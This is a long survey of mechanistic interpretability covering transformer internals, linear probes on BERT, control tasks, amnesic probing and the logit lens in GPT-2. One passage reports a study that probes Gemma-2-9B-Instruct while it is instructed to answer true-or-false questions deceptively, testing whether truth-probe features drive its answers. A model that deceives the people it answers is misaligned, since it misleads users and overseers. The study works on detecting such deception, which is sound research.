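# Mechanistic interpretability of language models, from the logit lens to the middle layers

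## What a transformer language model computes, and what researchers try to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its learned weights and the numbers those weights produce between input and output. Since about 2021, much of this work has been on language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all language models today are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

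Developers choose a transformer's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it uses to turn text into probabilities. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can record every number the model computes, but those numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

### One token's path through the model

To process the last token of "They fished from the river bank", the model first looks up a vector for "bank" in a learned table, the embedding matrix $W_E$. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. In GPT-2 Small, these vectors have 768 entries, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). Their sum, $h_0$, starts the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and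 that every layer adds to. Some models don't add a position vector. GPT-J applies position information only inside attention, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes, so its $h_0$ is just the table entry for the token.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each consists of an attention part and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network). Both parts take a normalised copy of the stream, compute something from it and add the result back:

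$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{norm}(h'_\ell))$$

Attention is the only place where token positions interact. Each attention part contains several heads (12 in GPT-2 Small), which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. A head multiplies the normalised vector $x$ at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $W_V x$. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at each position up to and including "bank", and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$:

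$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'} W_V x_{t'}$$

A head that puts most of its weight on "river" copies part of the vector at "river" into the vector at "bank", which later layers can use to distinguish a river bank from a financial one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this operation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it transfers from them.

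The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Here $W_1$ expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear one, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and $W_2$ projects the result back down. Many newer models have several alternative MLPs in each layer. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions and 128 MLPs per layer, with a router that scores them for each token.

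Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. GPT-2 and most of its successors normalise the copy of the stream that enters each part and leave the stream itself unchanged. As a result, the stream gets longer as outputs are added to it, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes. A disturbance at one layer also carries through to the end of the model by addition, as *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) notes for GPT-2. Researchers rely on this when they deliberately add vectors to the stream.

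After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the final vector into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L))$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total of the exponentials, which gives probabilities $p$ that sum to one. Training adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability that $p$ gave to the token that came next.

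Applying the update rule layer by layer gives $h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell}(a_\ell + m_\ell)$, where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $\ell$. Apart from the final rescaling, every logit is therefore a sum of contributions from identifiable components, and much interpretability work depends on this. It does not hold for every architecture. In its newest model series, DeepSeek widened the residual stream into several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes between layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). This mixing changes what earlier layers wrote, so the final state is no longer a simple sum of layer outputs.

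### What training pins down and what it leaves open

The two ends of the residual stream have a meaning that comes from outside the model. At the start, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about fishing as in one about a robbery, apart from any difference due to its position, because no attention head has yet added information from the other words. Elhage and colleagues showed that a "zero-layer" transformer, which has only the token embeddings to work with and multiplies them directly by the unembedding, can at best reproduce the statistics of token pairs, such as the high chance of "Obama" after "Barack".

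After the last layer, the model applies only a normalisation and one fixed matrix, $W_U$. If $h_L$ does not already hold the prediction in the directions that $W_U$ picks out, no later step can correct it, and the training loss goes up.

No term in the loss refers to an intermediate vector such as $h_6$, so training shapes it only through how later layers use it. Elhage and colleagues argued that the architecture also does little to determine what such a vector's coordinates mean. If we multiply the stream everywhere by a rotation $R$ and adjust every matrix that writes to the stream or takes input from it to match, the products stay the same because $R^\top R$ is the identity. The model then behaves identically, though each coordinate of each intermediate vector holds a different number. We therefore can't derive a meaning for coordinate 300 of $h_6$ from the architecture.

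In practice, some coordinates do stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Its experiments ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture constrains more than this suggests. $W_U$ and the value and output matrices of attention are linear maps. If such a map recovers some property from $h$ as $w \cdot h$, then the vectors for two texts with the same value of the property can differ only at right angles to $w$, so the property must lie along the same direction in every context. As a test, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 and replaced its unembedding with a small MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy,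 while a linear classifier on the same vectors reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a structure known from earlier work on modular arithmetic, and in those runs the linear classifier succeeded too. This is decent evidence that linear outputs encourage a model to store properties linearly. But the proof assumes that a linear map can recover the property, so it does not cover properties that only an MLP can recover, and it does not establish which properties a given layer stores.

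### From image networks to language models

Mechanistic interpretability got its name and its research programme from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and they could see in the weights how the network builds them. Each curve detector has positive weights from cruder curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. When they set all the weights by hand based on this explanation, the new neurons largely mimicked the originals.

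Olah and colleagues drew three claims from cases like this, which they called deliberately speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations (an activation is the set of numbers a model computes at some point for a given input). The second is that weights connect features into circuits that carry out identifiable computations. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, though they conceded that their evidence for this was anecdotal. They also reported a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make it much harder to interpret a network one neuron at a time.

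According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, the then dominant method of highlighting which pixels influenced a classification. The paper also traces how several of the field's researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and from images to text. At Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of the field as reverse-engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs.

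Researchers have disputed what counts as "mechanistic" more or less ever since. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word. In the strict sense, it covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. In a looser sense, it covers any research that describes a network's internals. People also use it for the work of one particular community with roots in AI safety, and now for interpretability research in general. Part of the irritation is about credit, since language researchers had been publishing studies of network internals since 2016 and saw newcomers rediscover their results.

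The disagreement affects which studies count as mechanistic interpretability. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, include any study that aims to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour through its internal components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require an intervention that supports a causal claim. A study showing that a model's activations reveal whether a sentence is true would meet the broader definition, but its finding would be preliminary under the stricter one until someone changed the activations and checked whether the output changed.

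### Reading, changing and decomposing activations

Reading an activation means translating it into something a person can understand, without changing the model's computation. A lens turns an activation from any layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, replaces $h_L$ with $h_\ell$ in the output formula. A probe is a small classifier, usually of the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property, such as part of speech or truth, from the activation.

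Researchers test what activations do by changing them. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's output or replaces it with a neutral value. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher can take the vector at "bank" from a sentence about a robbery, insert it at the same layer in the fishing sentence, and check whether the next-token probabilities shift towards words about money. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector, $\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the difference between the mean activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation and patching measure the indirect effect, which is the difference in some output metric with and without the change. Mueller and colleagues warn that this effect depends heavily on the replacement value. Different components can look important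 depending on whether the replacement is zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from one other input.

Decomposition is the search for the parts that make up an activation or a computation. Many methods treat an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of such directions from data. A circuit describes a computation as a subgraph of the model, whose nodes are heads, MLPs or features and whose edges show which nodes feed into which.

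### Decodable information and used information

If a probe accurately predicts a property from an activation, the activation contains information about that property, but the model may not use it. Elhage and colleagues observed that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so the stream can contain information that later layers no longer use. A probe can also detect part of a vector that lies in a direction no later weights respond to, even though removing that part wouldn't change the output.

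This can happen even in the last vector before the unembedding. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to choose among about 50 candidate answers. On trials where it chose wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time in one condition, against a chance rate of about 2%. The probe can recover the right answer because it learns its own weights, while the model's output depends on the fixed weights in $W_U$, which gave a wrong token the highest score.

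Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two kinds of information inside a single probe. They applied a published truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at layer 20 (about halfway up) into features, then ranked the features in two lists, one by their alignment with the probe and the other by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features made the top 100 of both lists. Ablating 16 features from both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

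Those headline figures slightly overstate the method's effect. The gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Some effect should also be expected from features that qualified because the output is sensitive to them. The result for the probe-only features is more informative. Removing them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but mostly didn't change the model's answers.

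How strongly decodable directions influence predictions varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts. In two Llama models, these directions decoded well and influenced word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded reasonably well but influenced predictions only weakly.

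Vectors can also affect a model's answer when probes find little relevant information in them, so a weak probe result is not a good reason to dismiss a layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

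Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe found by deleting it and seeing whether the output changes. For a probe with direction $w$, they replace $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$, which removes the component of $h$ along $w$. Barez and colleagues caution against reading too much into either outcome. If the output stays the same, the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere or compute the answer in another way. If the output changes, the deletion may have damaged some other property that overlaps with the same direction.

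## 2016–2020: trained probes and the layers of BERT

Researchers were using probes to examine the middle layers of neural networks several years before the logit lens appeared in 2020. Alain and Bengio (2016) set out the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and language researchers used the same approach to study at what depth a model handles grammar and meaning. Much of this work concerned BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in masked words. In early 2020, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT.

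### Training a probe layer by layer

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a finished model, saves the activation $h_k$ at layer $k$ for each one, and fits a linear classifier to the saved vectors:

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

Training adjusts only $W_k$ and $b_k$ and leaves the model's own weights frozen. The loss is the same kind used to train a language model, with the correct label in place of the next token. The researcher then trains a new classifier at each of the remaining layers and compares the errors on examples that none of the classifiers saw in training. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Fitting a linear classifier this way is a convex problem, so a layer can't look worse than its neighbour just because its probe got stuck in a poor local minimum.

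Alain and Bengio tried this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe after the first residual block got 94% of test images wrong. The error then fell almost without interruption, to 31% after the last block, although the training loss applies only to the network's final output.

Probes do better on later layers because those layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, although in a transformer this holds only for all token positions taken together, since a single position can gain information from others through attention. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easy a property is to extract, and a poor score in an early layer doesn't mean the property is absent. Nor is a good score proof that the model learned anything. In a small network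 for recognising handwritten digits, probes on randomly initialised layers cut the error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained.

### The best layers for linguistic tasks

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes for 17 tasks, from tagging parts of speech to deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. They compared BERT with OpenAI's first transformer language model and with several versions of ELMo, a slightly older system. Most of these versions used LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time.

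In the LSTMs, the first layer gave the best results on most tasks. In the transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. The best layers of the 24-layer BERT-large averaged 85.1 over the main tasks, against 59.9 for GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the surrounding words contribute.

Some of the low scores were due to the limits of the probe. On detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4, while an MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 47.5. On a harder syntactic task, naming the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's tree, the linear probe scored 67.5 and the MLP 78.8. An LSTM probe, which could combine vectors from several words, reached 85.0. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors lacked some of the information for this task, and that the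 LSTM probe had learned to compute it.

### How BERT's layers got an order

Older language software often worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, then working out its meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They used two measures to estimate the depth at which BERT handles each of eight linguistic tasks.

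For the first measure, they gave the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers' vectors for a word:

$$\bar{h} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

The probe learns the scale $\gamma$ and the numbers $a$ along with its other weights. The weights $s_\ell$ sum to one, so they give an average depth, which Tenney and colleagues called the centre of gravity:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

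We can't tell from a task's centre of gravity alone whether the task belongs to a particular region of layers. The centre of gravity would be 12 if half the task's weight were on layer 10 and half on layer 14, but also if half were on layer 2 and half on layer 22.

The second measure, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. The probe for layer $\ell$ can use that layer and everything below it, and $\Delta_\ell$ is its score minus the score of the previous probe. The expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

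$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that probes find linguistic information across BERT's layers in the traditional order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Individual sentences could depart from this order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the predicted semantic role of "toronto" settled by layer 2 or 3, while its predicted entity type changed from a place to an organisation, the team, over layers 3 to 7.

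The evidence for the order is weaker than the title suggests. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found that the expected layer correlated strongly with the supposed order of the eight tasks ($r = 0.933$), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$). They also found that the gain from adding a layer peaked within the first four layers for every task, and at the first layer for six of them. A task can therefore have a high expected layer because small gains continue through the later layers, even if none of those layers specialises in it. Niu and colleagues called the pipeline claim inconclusive at best, and thought the same data would fit syntactic and semantic information spread in parallel through all the layers.

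The layer measured for a task also depends on the choice of test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results on BERT, then sorted the examples by how many tokens the relevant words spanned. Longer spans generally needed higher layers. At every span length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities, but the order reversed if the dependency examples were all long and the entity examples all short. Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. A difference in average depth between two tasks may therefore only mean that one dataset has longer spans.

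### Syntax trees as distances

The probes described so far predict labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed one that looks for a whole syntax tree in the geometry of the activations. Their structural probe learns a matrix $B$ and, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) gives it, measures the distance between two words by

$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert_2$$

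The target for each pair of words is the number of steps between them in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "They fished from the river bank", a standard analysis links "river" directly to "bank", so their target distance is 1. Training adjusts $B$ to bring the predicted distances close to the targets across many sentences. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains how an algorithm turns the predicted distances for a new sentence into a tree, by finding the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the words.

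This method recovered trees from ELMo and BERT much better than from baselines with only word-level information, according to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021). This is harder to achieve than a good tagging score, because a single linear map has to fit the relations between all pairs of words. It still doesn't establish that BERT represents abstract syntax, because words that are close in a tree are often close in the sentence and often occur together in text. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on cues like these.

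### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a more general objection. If a vector identifies the word it came from, a flexible enough probe can memorise that "river" is a noun and "fished" a verb, and so score well even if the model does not represent parts of speech.

To measure how much a probe can memorise, they made a control task for each linguistic one. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for every distinct word and assigned it to each occurrence of that word, so "bank" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No knowledge of grammar helps with this. The probe has to work out which word it has and remember the arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

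$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on a control task with random tags, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, an MLP probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Reducing the MLP's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity on part-of-speech tagging to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

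Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer might have led in accuracy because word identity is easier to recover from it.

This dependence on word identity also weakens the measure, because a control score reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how clearly the vectors identify words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task. By selectivity it would have ranked worst among the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

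Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer. Success depended partly on where in the reasoning the activation came from, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

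### Removing a property and checking the predictions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted linguistic properties from BERT's activations to test whether the model uses them. Removing a single probe direction is usually not enough, because a new probe can find the same property along another direction. They therefore trained a linear probe, projected the activations onto the space where that probe has no signal, and repeated this on the result until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

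Any large deletion damages a vector, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, the model predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
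|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is the most convincing, because random removal did little harm. The dependency result means much less, because both targeted and random removal left hardly any of the vector. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but the output layer doesn't use. Probes detected them far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet word prediction improved very slightly when they were removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from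 removal, though six is a small sample.

These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. On determiners such as "the", it fell from 82% to 17%, compared with a fall from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "and" before the removal and "rotate" after it.

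Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties at earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run. With the words visible, removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points, even though probes could decode it well at every layer. With the words masked, layer 3 and its neighbours mattered most, along with layer 12. The first result conflicts with the pipeline account, which places part of speech early. But a small effect from an early deletion may only mean that later layers rebuilt the property. With the words visible, after a deletion in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered part of speech to within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

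### Why BERT is a poor guide to next-token models

BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the vector for a word can take in information from the words before and after it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the evidence that "toronto" is a team comes after the name, and BERT can use it to revise the vector at "toronto" from one layer to the next. In a model such as GPT-2, attention at that position reaches only "he", "smoked" and "toronto" itself, so no layer can use the evidence there, and it can affect only the vectors at later positions.

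BERT's final vector is also used to predict the word at its own position, while GPT-2's is used to predict the next word. Information about the current word may therefore become harder to extract near the top of GPT-2 for a reason that doesn't apply to BERT.

Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's left-to-right transformer averaged 75.0 on their main tasks, against 84.1 for a BERT with the same number of layers. But OpenAI had trained its model on about a quarter as much text, all in lower case, which makes names harder to recognise. So we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the direction of attention.

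Recent work on next-token models only partly supports the order attributed to BERT's layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntactic processing comes before semantic processing, which its experiments partially confirm. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 models and found that one syntactic effect, tied to clauses with a tensed verb, was detectable in a median of 94% of layers, which makes it hard to assign to a stage. Researchers who later probed next-token models for truth, place and time had to work out again which layers were relevant.

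One experiment by Liu and colleagues came close to a lens. They froze each layer of ELMo in turn and trained a new output classifier on it to predict the next and previous words. In the LSTM versions, higher layers generally did better. In a transformer version, the top layer did best, but performance didn't improve steadily through the middle layers. Layers that were good at predicting neighbouring words tended to be worse for the linguistic probes. Hewitt and Liang's objection applies here too, because each layer had its own newly trained classifier, and some of the accuracy may have come from the classifier rather than the layer.

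## 2020–2023: reading a next-token guess from every layer

The logit lens was introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes an activation from the middle of a model and passes it to the model's own output step, skipping the layers in between. It requires no training, so it avoids the problem of a trained classifier learning part of the task itself. By 2023, researchers had found several models on which it fails and had built a trained version, the tuned lens, to replace it.

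### How the logit lens works

The logit lens puts an earlier activation $h_\ell$ in the formula that the model applies to its final activation $h_L$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Since $h_L$ is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, the lens shows what the model would predict if those additions were zero.

A toy model has three layers, a two-dimensional residual stream and a three-token vocabulary. Its input is "They fished from the river". The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "and", (1.5, 1.5) for "water" and (0, 2) for "bank". After layer 1, the stream at "river" is (1.4, 0.2). Layer 2 adds (0.6, 1.8) and layer 3 adds (−1, 5). Normalisation divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 1 after layer 1, 2 after layer 2 and 5 after layer 3.

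| Layer | Residual stream | Normalised | "and" | "water" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) | **57%** | 38% | 5% |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 21% | **58%** | 21% |
| 3 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 5% | 38% | **57%** |

At layer 2, for example, the logits are 2, 3 and 2, and softmax turns them into 21%, 58% and 21%. The top guess changes from "and", a common word that could follow almost anything, to "water" and then to "bank". The model itself computes only the last row, because its output step runs once, on the final vector. The guesses at layers 1 and 2 are the researcher's translation of what the stream holds at those layers.

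### Guesses inside a 48-layer GPT-2

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist ran it on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and plotted the top token at each position for every second layer.

In the first few layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking. Later layers mostly adjusted the order and the probabilities.

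Many of the wrong guesses from intermediate layers were sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the first piece of "autoregressive", it showed "oreceptor" before the model reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million". The final prediction there was a comma, not the correct "billion".

Some predictions formed much later. In one test, the text mentioned what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because "when people say" had already appeared and the model could simply have copied the word that followed it. In another example, the text repeated itself many times, but even after several rounds the lens showed the repetition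 only in the upper half of the model.

These plots cover a few passages and don't average over a large sample of text. They showed that the method gives intelligible results on GPT-2, but not how typical each pattern is.

### What happens to the input token

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so if we apply the lens to the embedding of "plasma" before any layer has run, the top token is "plasma". nostalgebraist expected the early layers to look like the input, the late layers to look like the output, and the middle layers to change gradually from one to the other.

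To check, the post compared distributions by their KL divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution $q$ approximates a distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

With the model's final output as $p$, the divergence was very large at the embedding, dropped sharply after the first layer, and then declined smoothly. After that first layer, the stream already looked more like the output, 47 layers later, than like the input.

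One reader suggested in the comments that a large jump at the first layer is natural. The embedding represents only one word, so any prediction based on it is bound to be poor. The first layer is the first that can use the hundreds of words before that word.

Two other readers pointed out that KL divergence isn't a true distance and suggested measuring from the input as well. In an addendum, nostalgebraist did this and found a much smaller jump. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Later layers preserved the input token very well at the first "plasma". Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. By that reasoning, the model should also have preserved "G" and "PT", the pieces of "GPT", at their first appearance, but it preserved them much less.

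Essentially the same technique gives very different results in BERT. A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues applied BERT's output layer to each of its hidden layers and recovered the input sentence (*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, 2020). In most of the models they tested, the intermediate layers reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens. At layer 3, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" came back with one wrong token.

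Much of this difference comes from the training tasks. BERT predicts the token at each vector's own position, so a layer that resembles the input also resembles the output. GPT-2 predicts the next token, so the longer its residual stream resembles the current token, the fewer layers remain to produce the next one.

### Why the output matrix works on middle layers

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. As nostalgebraist noted, the lens would return gibberish on a model that performed the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated the residual stream in every layer.

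The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. One is the residual connection, which leaves the stream unchanged if a layer adds nothing. A layer has to learn something specific to change the coordinates, so they stay the same unless training favors changing them.

The other is weight decay, a training term that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the stream has to move by 1 along some direction, and the movement a layer produces is proportional to the size of its weights. If one layer produces the whole movement, the penalty is $1^2 = 1$. If ten layers each move the stream by 0.1, the penalty is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. Training therefore favours many small steps over one large one.

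These pressures would explain why the distributions change smoothly, though nostalgebraist conceded that they don't explain the abrupt change at the first layer. They also can't be a complete explanation, because Kao and colleagues observed that the earlier layers of BERT-large reproduced the input much less accurately than those of the smaller BERT-base, even though both models have the same residual connections and normalisation.

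Because the input is lost early, nostalgebraist conjectured that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". On this view, the first layer converts each token into a guess about the next one, and the remaining layers refine these guesses in light of one another. The post labels this view speculative and adds that the lens shows only some of what is in an activation, which probably also contains information that a ranking of tokens can't express.

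### Models on which the logit lens fails

In a follow-up notebook in 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3. A variant that kept the last layer and applied the output step to $h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)$, where $F_L$ is the last layer's update, helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens's tokens made no sense before layer 21 of 32.

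They found a different failure in two other open models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token. This is the opposite of what the post found in GPT-2, and it is evidence against "predictive space" being a general feature of next-token models. These models may keep the input token for longer, or the lens may pick up a different kind of information in each model, which would make comparisons between them unreliable.

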